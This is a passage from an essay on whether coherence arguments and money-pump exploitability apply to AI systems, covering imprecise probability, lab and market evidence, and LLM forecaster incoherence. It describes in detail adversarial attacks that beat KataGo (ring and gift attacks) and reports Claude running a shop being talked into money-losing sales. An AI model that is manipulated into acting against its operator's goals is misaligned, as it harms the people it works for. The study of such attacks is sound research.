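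*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence to guide people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. Making the rate as low as possible would sometimes be a mistake. In the earlier example, a bettor multiplies two secret primes and asks about the last digit of the smaller one, and the agent gives 0.25 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. Arithmetic makes one of these answers certain, so the agent's credence in the right digit is 0.75 too low, and its rate of incoherence is 0.75.

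The agent could reduce this rate to 0.50 by pricing every digit at 0.50. But then anyone, even without knowing the factors, could sell it one ticket on each digit for a total of $2 and pay out only $1. At 0.25 each, a bettor who can't factor the number has no sure profit. So a change that makes an agent less exploitable by an unlimited bettor can make it more exploitable by an ordinary one.

### Accepting only bets that one can prove harmless

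Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, limit what the agent has to recognise. In the standard theory of imprecise probability, an agent must accept every bet that can't lose and must never commit itself to one that always loses. Suppose a bet's payoff depends on two unknown numbers *x* and *y*, which can take any value, and equals

4*x*⁴ + 4*x*³*y* − 3*x*²*y*² + 5*y*⁴.

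The minus sign makes it look as if this bet could lose money. But the payoff is equal to

(2*x*² + *xy* − 2*y*²)² + (*y*² + 2*xy*)²,

and a sum of squares is never negative, so the agent can safely accept.

Deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial can be negative is NP-hard, but checking whether it is a sum of squares is much easier. A computer lists the products that could appear inside the squares, here *x*², *xy* and *y*², then searches for a suitable table of coefficients by semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require the agent to accept every bet whose payoff is a sum of squares. It must never accept a bet that always loses and whose loss is a sum of squares. The agent must still accept sums and positive multiples of bets it accepts.

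Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Benavoli and colleagues give the example

1 + *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ − *x*²*y*².

This payoff is always at least 26/27, or about 0.96, but their theory allows the agent to value it at −31. Such an agent would pay someone $31 to take over the bet. Anyone with enough computing power to see that the payoff is always positive would agree and gain at least $31.96, whatever *x* and *y* turned out to be.

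From that person's point of view, the agent's beliefs are not probabilities. An average of numbers that are all at least 0.96 can't be −31 unless some of the weights are negative. Under the standard theory, negative probabilities are a sign of incoherence. Benavoli and colleagues treat them as a consequence of limited computation, because the agent breaks no rule that it could check with sums of squares.

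The agent doesn't have to assign such values. Suppose it starts with commitments that avoid sure loss and adds only what it can derive from them by sums of squares. Benavoli and colleagues prove that its buying prices are then never higher than those a perfect reasoner would derive from the same commitments. The agent may miss good bets, but even an unlimited bettor can't force a sure loss on it. It can be forced into a sure loss only if its original commitments contain an undetected one, or if it settles on exact values, like −31, that go beyond what it can prove.

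The agent can find more proofs by allowing polynomials of higher degree. If the unknown quantities lie in a suitable bounded region, its prices approach the perfect reasoner's as the degree increases. The amount of computation also grows quickly. With ten unknowns, the table of coefficients has 286 rows for polynomials of degree 6 and 8,008 rows for degree 12. In a test on 22 options on the S&P 500 share index, the prices from sums of squares matched the exact ones. But the only unknown was the index's future level, and every nonnegative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares.

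### A different test misses different bets

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, apply the same idea with another test. Their bets depend on unknown chances, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The agent must accept a bet if it can write the payoff as a sum of products of the chances of the possible outcomes, with no negative coefficients. These products are called Bernstein polynomials, and a linear program can check whether such a sum exists.

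Suppose *s* and *t* are the chances of two outcomes, and a bet pays *s*² − *st* + *t*². This is never negative, but an agent that uses the Bernstein test with products of degree 2 can only prove that it is at least −0.5. Higher degrees bring this bound closer to zero, but no finite degree reaches it. An agent that checks for sums of squares would accept the bet immediately, because the payoff equals ¾(*s* − *t*)² + ¼(*s* + *t*)². If a bet pays *st* instead, the Bernstein test accepts it immediately, but the sum-of-squares test with polynomials of degree 2 does not, even if the agent knows that *s* and *t* can't be negative. So reasoners can't all be ranked from weaker to stronger, since each of these agents can prove a bet safe that the other can't.

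Benavoli and colleagues also describe an agent that accepts a sure loss under the Bernstein test. Let *a* be the chance that one coin lands heads and *b* the chance that another does. A bet that costs (*a* − *b*)² + *a*(1 − *a*) + 0.10 dollars always loses at least 10 cents. But the agent values (*a* − *b*)² at −1/3 and *a*(1 − *a*) at 1/6, so it expects to gain about 7 cents.

The same agent expects each coin to land heads half the time, and once it sees one coin land, it is certain that the other will match. No probability distribution over the coins' chances gives all of the agent's values. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to entanglement in quantum theory, which they interpret as a theory of bounded rationality of the same general kind.

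### Limits on bettors and limits on proofs

A limit on the agent's proofs can also be read as a limit on bettors. The agent that uses sums of squares is safe from anyone who must prove a sure profit by sums of squares, just as an agent on Dragonevskiy's ladder is safe from anyone who can combine only *k* propositions. Either agent can be safe from these bettors even though no probability function fits all its beliefs, but a less limited bettor may be able to exploit it.

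The beliefs fail to be probabilities in different ways. On Dragonevskiy's ladder, the agent's credences in any *k* propositions look like ordinary probabilities, and the inconsistency appears only when someone combines more than *k*. Under the theory of Benavoli and colleagues, an agent that has settled on exact values always values a package at the sum of its parts, but it may give a negative value to a payoff that is never negative.

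These theories are easier to apply than logical induction because they concern the prices an agent posts now. If the logical relations are known, someone can calculate the most that a bettor limited to *k* propositions could win and compare it with a tolerance. But an agent that meets this standard for a fixed *k* can stay equally incoherent forever, whereas a logical inductor's prices become fully coherent in the limit.

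These results also support part of Yudkowsky's argument that a more powerful agent can repair whatever humans can predict. When a bettor solves the linear program for his best book, the program's dual gives the nearest coherent credences for the propositions in that book. Finding a flaw and correcting it locally therefore take about the same amount of computation. Correcting the credences in one set of propositions may make another set incoherent, but for a fixed *k* a larger linear program can adjust all the sets together in polynomial time. This works only if the agent knows the same logical relations as the bettor. A bettor who has multiplied the primes himself knows the factors of the product, and the agent doesn't.

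## What must an exploiter have, and how often do real ones profit?

A linear program can calculate the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make from an agent's prices, but the agent loses nothing until someone places those bets. The avoidance premise, that pressure will remove exploitable inconsistencies from advanced AI systems, therefore depends on how much an agent loses through them in practice. One philosophical objection to the premise is that full immunity is probably not worth having when these losses are weighed against the effort of removing the inconsistencies.

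### What immunity is worth and what it costs

An agent gains no practical benefit from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation, though a possible loss may reveal something about its beliefs. Anyone who runs a money pump on an AI system needs knowledge of its preferences, a motive and something to trade, as did the dean who took bribes to change a contract. If the system has circular preferences over three grades of a rare mineral, only someone with a supply of the mineral can exploit it.

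An agent immune to money pumps can still be exploited in other ways. Employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters lie to their victims, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and states threaten force. These methods all work on a victim with perfectly consistent preferences. Immunity still has some value, because a money pump may be the easiest method, or the only one left against a system that is hard to deceive or threaten.

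Effort spent making a system's preferences consistent could instead go into something such as teaching it about financial markets, which might protect its money better. Consistency also takes a lot of computation. It has another drawback when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A, and its maker, which prefers C, will see this as paying to make things worse. The maker might still accept this if real exploiters were already charging it $50 for each trade around the cycle.

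Some successful institutions tolerate inconsistency. Company boards face hard competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks Z above X and X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z and Z above X. Each is consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A democracy can go through the same cycle over several elections if each new government has different preferences. Either people rarely exploit these cycles, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

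The comparison with AI is loose because a board decides what to vote on and when. An outsider can't make it vote three times in one afternoon, but an AI system that has to answer every offer lacks this protection.

More intelligence might make consistency harder. Many non-human animals seem to obey the axioms of expected utility theory more closely than people do, possibly because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

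### Money pumps in the laboratory

Experimenters have run money pumps on people using preference reversal, which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported in 1968. Participants choose between a "P bet", which offers a good chance of a small prize, and a "dollar bet", which offers a small chance of a larger one. Many choose the P bet but put a higher price on the dollar bet. An experimenter can sell such a person the dollar bet, swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for less. In one interview, a participant paid 550 points for a bet, swapped it for another, sold that one for 401, and asked how many times they were going to do this. The experimenter gained 149 points.

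In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants through such cycles whenever their choices and prices clashed. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit and applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants mainly changed their answers by lowering their price for the dollar bet. In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren got the same effects just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples.

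These results support the avoidance premise, since an obvious loss, or even a warning, removed the inconsistency. But Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet such obvious pumps outside confidence tricks. They think people avoid those tricks mostly by following simple rules that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep.

Loomes and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary trading has the same effect. They had 175 people bid for bets and offer them for sale in six rounds of auctions, with nobody exploiting their inconsistencies. In the first selling round, 49 of the 76 people who had chosen the P bet asked a higher price for the dollar bet. By the sixth round this number fell to 42, but the number with the opposite inconsistency rose from 10 to 19, so the total number of inconsistent people went from 59 to 61. In the buying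 auctions, the total went from 49 to 53.

Trading did reduce another anomaly. People tend to ask more for a bet they own than they would pay to get it, and for the dollar bet the average gap fell from £1.46 to £0.53. Nobody can profit from this gap, because that would mean buying from someone at a high price and selling back at a low one. So the harmless anomaly shrank, while the one that an exploiter could use remained. At the average prices in the first round, an exploiter could have sold someone the dollar bet for £3.93, swapped it for the P bet, and bought that back for £3.49, a profit of 44 pence. In the last round he would have made 46 pence. (These averages include people who preferred the dollar bet and would have refused the swap.)

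This is probably because an auction corrects people only when a mistake costs them something, such as when they pay more for a bet than it is worth to them. It doesn't compare their prices for two bets with their choice between them.

### When exploiters compete

Loomes and colleagues add that an exploiter can pump a consumer only if no one else can offer that consumer a deal. In the taxi case, if other drivers are waiting, one can offer the $50 ride for $40, another for $30, and so on until the fare only covers the cost of driving. If driving cost nothing, the passenger would still ride in circles but pay nothing.

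Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition can protect consumers whose preferences change over time, such as someone who plans to save next month but then spends the money. They assume that how much a consumer values spending in one period doesn't depend on what she consumes in another, but they allow her any beliefs about her own future behaviour, including false ones. A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but competition eliminates the exploiters' profits, and in equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her strictly worse off.

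In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) say that this protection requires a market without transaction costs. With these costs, consumers can lose money through a series of trades, but this is plausible only if they misjudge their own future behaviour.

Suppose a gym charges $70 a month for membership or $12 for a single visit. A customer expects to go ten times a month, which would cost $120 in single visits, so she joins. She goes only four times, which would have cost $48. She might get her money back by selling her unused visits, but the gym doesn't allow it. Rival gyms might bring down the monthly fee, but one that charges only by the visit would have to charge less than $7 to attract her, because she still expects to go ten times. Firms can therefore earn money from customers who misjudge their own behavior, even when those customers could go elsewhere.

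Competition weakens the avoidance premise where it protects inconsistent consumers, because they no longer suffer the losses that would push them to change, and consistent competitors have no advantage over them. Yariv and Laibson similarly conclude that markets eliminate time-inconsistent preferences only under certain conditions.

### How much a household could lose

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum estimated how much an exploiter could extract from ordinary shoppers. Suppose a packet of coffee costs $4 and a packet of tea $2 in the first month, and a shopper spends $20 on four packets of coffee and two of tea. In the second month the prices are reversed, and she spends $20 on two packets of coffee and four of tea. Her choices are inconsistent because she chose each basket over the other when the other would have cost $4 less.

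If she buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x*′ at prices *p*′, the money pump cost is

*p* · (*x* − *x*′) + *p*′ · (*x*′ − *x*),

where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. In this case the cost is $4 + $4 = $8. The money pump index divides this by what she spent on the two baskets, which gives $8/$40, or 20 per cent.

To collect the $8, an exploiter would have to buy each basket when it was cheap and sell it to her at the price she actually paid. But she bought the first basket before the month when it was cheap, so he would need the old prices to return. Echenique and colleagues call him a fictional character and use him only to measure inconsistency. Her loss can still be real without him, since she could have bought the same two baskets for $32 by swapping the months. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the amount someone could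 pump from a consumer is a useful measure of how far she departs from maximising a stable utility function.

Echenique and colleagues used checkout records for 494 households in a Midwestern American city over two years, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at least once, but the money pump index averaged only about 6 per cent, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on food. The typical household had two or three inconsistencies. Two inconsistencies covering four different months would come to about $51 of the roughly $5,500 spent over the two years.

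Some of this apparent inconsistency may come from the price data, which record shelf prices even though a shopper with a coupon may have paid less. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors as large as typical coupon discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test's design makes rejection less likely, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before it rejected even 5 per cent of the violations. Counting violations is also a poor way to judge rationality. When they simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 were inconsistent.

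With 26 periods, purchases can form more than 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013), in a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, show that calculating a household's mean or median index over all its cycles is NP-hard, while calculating the maximum or minimum takes only polynomial time. An exploiter would want the maximum, so this hardness result does not protect the household.

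The household is safe mainly because an exploiter would gain little. He would have to learn the family's shopping habits, store groceries and persuade the family to buy from him, for about $25 a year.

### Where the prices are public

Exploiters have done much better on Polymarket, a website where people trade tickets on future events at public prices. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimate that traders made a profit of about $40 million from inconsistent prices there during the period studied.

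They distinguish two kinds of opportunity. Within a single market, the prices of all the outcomes may not add up to a dollar, as in the weather example. Across markets, the prices of logically related events may be inconsistent. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if a basketball team wins costs 42 cents, but a ticket that pays a dollar if the same team wins by at least six points costs 45 cents. A trader buys the first ticket and the opposite of the second, which costs 55 cents and pays a dollar unless the team wins by six or more. He has spent 97 cents, and at least one ticket will pay a dollar. Both will if the team wins by fewer than six points.

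Finding clashes across markets takes more work, because comparing two markets with *n* and *m* conditions by brute force requires on the order of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ comparisons. Saguillo and colleagues therefore narrowed the search to markets that were close in time and topic and had suitable logical links, and experts checked the results. A trader can take similar shortcuts because he needs to find only some of the clashes.

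A visible gap can also be worth less than it seems. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examines basketball markets, where Polymarket charges no trading fee. It groups consecutive sightings of the same gap into one episode and assumes that a trader can exploit each episode only once. Suppose a 3-cent gap appears in 20 consecutive snapshots, with 50 pairs of tickets on offer. The trader makes $1.50, not the $30 you would get by adding up the snapshots, because the 50 pairs are gone once he has bought them.

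Delay also reduces the profit. If the two tickets that cost 97 cents pay out after tonight's game, the trader earns 3 per cent in a day. If they take a year to pay out, he might do better with a savings account, so the gap can stay open for a long time even though everyone can see it.

The traders on the losing side of these deals need not be inconsistent. One person may sell tickets on a candidate at 48 cents while another sells tickets against the same candidate at 49 cents. Each may have coherent credences and disagree with the other, but an exploiter can buy both tickets for 97 cents. The $40 million therefore shows that people will look for logical inconsistencies when they can see the prices and trade on them immediately, but it doesn't measure anyone's irrationality.

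Competition between exploiters doesn't protect these traders. Laibson and Yariv's result describes a market in equilibrium, after prices have adjusted, but exploiters on Polymarket profit before prices adjust. They race to accept an offer at its posted price, so competition determines which of them profits but doesn't get the seller a better price.

### Which agents should expect to lose money

An inconsistency becomes expensive when an agent commits to prices that strangers can see and trade on before the agent corrects them. The exploiter's gain must also cover any costs, including the cost of waiting to be paid. An agent that deals privately and can refuse offers is much safer, unless it misjudges its own future choices or has only one trading partner.

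An AI system that accepts offers automatically could resemble a Polymarket trader more than a household. Outsiders might learn its preferences by asking it thousands of questions, and anyone who obtained its source code could search for flaws in private. A flaw worth $25 a year in one copy would be worth $25 million a year across a million copies. The developer would then have a strong reason to repair it, and could do so in every copy at once.

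## Can a weaker opponent exploit a stronger system?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a stronger agent will already have removed any flaw that a weaker one could find. Repairing a flaw after someone has found it does not satisfy this assumption. The board game Go is a good test of the assumption. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016.

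### A strategy that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

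The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. While planning, the adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict its likely replies. The first version needed only 20 processor-days of training and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

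Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but very slowly. In tests of 50 games each, the adversary still won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, where KataGo would need over an hour per move on a good home computer.

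The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It was trained with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, the researchers' online collection of game records.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports a series in which he won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

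Ordinary good play achieves much less. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat a later version of KataGo two games to one, but he started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he played a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He seems to have won by protecting his lead rather than by exploiting a blind spot.

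### Defences that stop only the old attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 a new network won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

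Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much training on attack positions. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, a newly trained adversary still beat it in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. Another adversary found an attack that didn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. After the developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, yet another ring adversary won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

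Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo rarely lost to earlier adversaries, but the last adversary beat it in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without playing the intermediate versions and with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the final KataGo, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the arms race had made KataGo harder to attack.

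The ring attack also works against a Go program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a ring that crosses half of it. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top humans, but a retrained ring adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games.

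To a human, the rings in these attacks differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea, which amateurs pick up quickly.

A network that mixes the two types may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues reported that such a network cut the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 games from the original adversary, and every defence so far has worked fairly well against existing attacks. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training on blind spots continued through 2025. In August 2026 the KataGo project began moving its training to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Whether they are still vulnerable to rings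 will remain an open question until somebody trains a new adversary against them.

### Did KataGo lose because it was incoherent?

KataGo loses to weaker opponents because it misjudges a position. This is not a money pump, since KataGo prefers winning to losing throughout. An expected-utility maximiser with the same false belief would lose the same way.

One could still call the false belief incoherent, but then every mistake in Go would be incoherent too. Go involves no chance or hidden information, so logic alone determines whether a player can save a ring of stones, and a fully coherent agent would know the answer. An agent would have to play perfectly to be coherent in this sense.

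KataGo's estimates also have a narrower fault, which is that anyone who knows the trick can predict their fall from above 99 per cent to almost nothing. Suppose KataGo traded tickets that pay one dollar if it wins, priced at its own estimate of its chances. The adversary could sell it a ticket for 99 cents in the middle of each game. At 4,096 visits KataGo wins 2.7 per cent of the games, so the adversary would pay out 2.7 cents per ticket on average and keep about 96. The bettor who asked about a lemma before trading on a theorem also profited from a shift he could foresee, though his profit was certain and the adversary's is only an average.

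In Yudkowsky's terms, KataGo is not efficient relative to Pelrine, because he can systematically predict its mistakes. This is direct evidence against the premise that a more capable agent will have removed the flaws that weaker agents can find. It counts against the conclusion about coherence only by weakening the argument for it.

### What an AI shopkeeper lost

Losses in commerce are harder to classify because the agent's goals are less clear. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to "generate profits", but it lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money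 while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for keeping customer records, and opened more machines. The business became profitable, but the agent was still prone to manipulation and legal errors. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

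Suppose the shopkeeper buys a cube for $80 and a customer persuades it to accept $10. At least three explanations are possible:

- The agent wants only profit, and the customer has convinced it that a cheap cube will bring in more business. The agent has a false belief, and an expected-utility maximiser that trusted the customer would make the same sale.
- The agent wants to please people as well as make money. The shop's owner loses $70, but the agent may have got what it wanted. This is a real possibility, since The Decoder notes that AI agents often act too friendly when they lack strict guidelines.
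- The agent has no stable price for anything. It sells the customer a cube for $10, buys it back for $50, and would do so again. Or it gives up $70 to please one customer and refuses to give up $5 to please another just as much.

The coherence argument covers only the agent without stable prices. A gullible agent needs better judgement about whom to believe, which more consistent preferences wouldn't provide. An overly generous agent needs different preferences. The tungsten sales fit any of these three explanations, so they are evidence that people can exploit a capable system by talking to it, but not that its preferences were inconsistent.

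A controlled experiment could separate these causes. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acting for customers search for, negotiate with and pay AI agents acting for businesses. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so experimenters can measure how much the customers gain and how much manipulation and bias affect the agents. For example, they could show a customer's agent the same offers in a different order. If its choice changed, and it wasn't just breaking a tie, its preferences would depend on something that should not matter to it. If the agent switched only after a seller made a false claim, the seller would have manipulated its beliefs.

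### Are these systems optimised enough?

A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that his claim concerns "sufficiently optimized" agents, and that these systems don't qualify. KataGo can't detect that it keeps losing to rings of stones and modify itself in response. It trained mostly against itself, so its opponent had the same blind spots and never exploited them. The shopkeeper was an early attempt, and newer models made a profit where it had lost money.

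Some of the Go evidence supports this reply. Attacks on KataGo now require more computation, and stopping known attacks requires little. In the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so a more efficient way to find attacks might let a developer find and fix them all. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or whether new adversaries will always be able to exploit it in new ways. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which suggests one deep flaw more than an endless supply of separate ones, although nine rounds of training did not remove it.

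The reply also requires a measure of how optimised a system is that doesn't depend on whether anyone has exploited it. Otherwise every exploited system will count as insufficiently optimised, and the premise will predict nothing. The obvious measure is how well the system usually performs. KataGo does extremely well by that measure, in a setting that ought to favour it because its opponents can only place stones or pass. A better measure might be how thoroughly the training process, or the system itself, has searched for the system's worst mistakes. With that measure the reply is plausible, but the premise becomes that a thorough search for weaknesses protects a system from weaker opponents, rather than that greater capability does.

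A general agent might search for its own weaknesses without being told to, as Omohundro expected self-improving systems to do. KataGo can't, so its defeats are weak evidence about such an agent. They do show that skill at a task, even far beyond the human level, is not enough to prevent exploitation by a weaker opponent.

### Who counts as an available adversary?

Go enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo as a practice partner from 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Against humans working alone, KataGo might have seemed unexploitable. According to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*, a program then played more than a million games to find a blind spot, and Pelrine memorised the method.

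This discovery expanded the set of strategies that human opponents could find, but it didn't change the network that KataGo's users had downloaded. Relative unexploitability therefore depends on both an agent and its opponents at a particular time, so a system can lose it without changing. Discoveries are also much easier to spread than to make. The search for the ring attack took more than 2,000 processor-days, but an expert can copy the result from game records.

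A weaker opponent also has a better chance if it can practise on a fixed copy of the system. A human professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game, but a fixed network keeps making the same mistake, so an adversary can keep trying until something works. Tseng and colleagues suggest that developers might update the system while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

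Keeping a system private is only a partial defence. The adversary trained only against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. Humans have adapted the method more successfully, using it to beat several Go programs, including the privately owned FineArt. Someone could therefore learn to exploit a private system by practising on a similar public one.

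An agent's adversaries also include other AI systems and people who use them. If people use a program to look for an agent's flaws, the agent has to be ahead of the program as well as the people. Even that may not be enough, since KataGo lost to an adversary that was much worse at Go and had far less computation behind it. As AI tools improve, the claim that humans cannot exploit an advanced agent has to cover more capable adversaries.

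One measure that Tseng and colleagues propose is how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins, which doesn't require a list of possible opponents. At $50 per processor-day, an attack that takes 500 processor-days would cost $25,000, which few hobbyists would spend on beating a Go program. If the price fell to $5, the attack would cost $2,500, and many more people could afford it. A developer who runs a private system can respond by limiting queries or retiring the old version. But KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so anyone can keep practising against the old ones.

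## How incoherent are current AI systems?

KataGo and the AI shopkeeper lost to weaker opponents, but a perfectly consistent agent with the same false beliefs could have lost too. Researchers can measure inconsistency more directly by asking a language model many related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Zhu and Griffiths did this in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) and found that models systematically break basic rules of probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested forecasts against selected rules and showed that a forecaster can improve inconsistent forecasts, on average across events, however the events turn out.

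### Betting against a forecaster

Andrews and Sarkar search for every violation in a set of forecasts at once. They took 100 "stock-days", each a share on a particular date between August and December 2025, and showed a model the share's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges except none and all four, which makes 14 questions per stock-day. They asked each question in a separate session so the model couldn't see its other answers.

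A linear program then chose the bettor's bets and calculated the guaranteed profit per unit staked, as in the example of the three return ranges. This calculation doesn't require data on how the shares performed, because a guaranteed profit is the same whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore also ask about returns two, five and ten years ahead, where they found guaranteed profits between 0.007 and 0.008. In all, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

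The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. On the basic questions, a bettor's guaranteed profit against it averaged about 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar of face value. Rounding can't explain this, since the models gave their answers to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. On 6 of the 100 stock-days, the bettor was sure of a profit of at least 1 per cent. For the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199. Guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, so on a typical day at least one of this model's 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

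Accuracy varied much less between models, with the average squared error of their forecasts ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Some of the newer models may have been trained on the real returns. A model that had memorised them would score well on both measures, so the true link may be weaker.

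GPT-OSS-120B was more incoherent when the questions were more closely related. When Andrews and Sarkar showed it two shares at once and added 16 questions about both prices together, the profit a bettor could guarantee against it rose by 0.0024. Extra questions can raise this profit but not lower it, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were logically related. The guaranteed profit was higher for the closely related sets, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days.

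Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person asking for the forecast, and some notes raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The notes that raised it most said that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 per cent, or that the person felt optimistic. Even a note that the person's phone battery was at 70 per cent, or that they had drunk coffee that morning, made the answers less coherent. So did some information that a forecaster might want, such as the company's name or a headline about it.

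Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one session removed almost all of its incoherence. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95 per cent of cases. Its answers to each question were therefore stable, but slightly inconsistent with its answers to the other questions.

The findings about linked questions and irrelevant notes rest on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, which gave about 345,500 of the answers. The other 14 models answered only the basic questions. Nobody could trade on any of the forecasts, so the profits measure only how inconsistent the answers were.

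### Is next-word prediction to blame?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that incoherence of this kind comes from the way language models work. Given some text, a model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then outputs the most likely word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. When asked how probable an event is, it estimates which statement about probability is most likely to come next. Goldstein thinks this differs in structure from judging how likely the event is, and that only the second task can obey the laws of probability.

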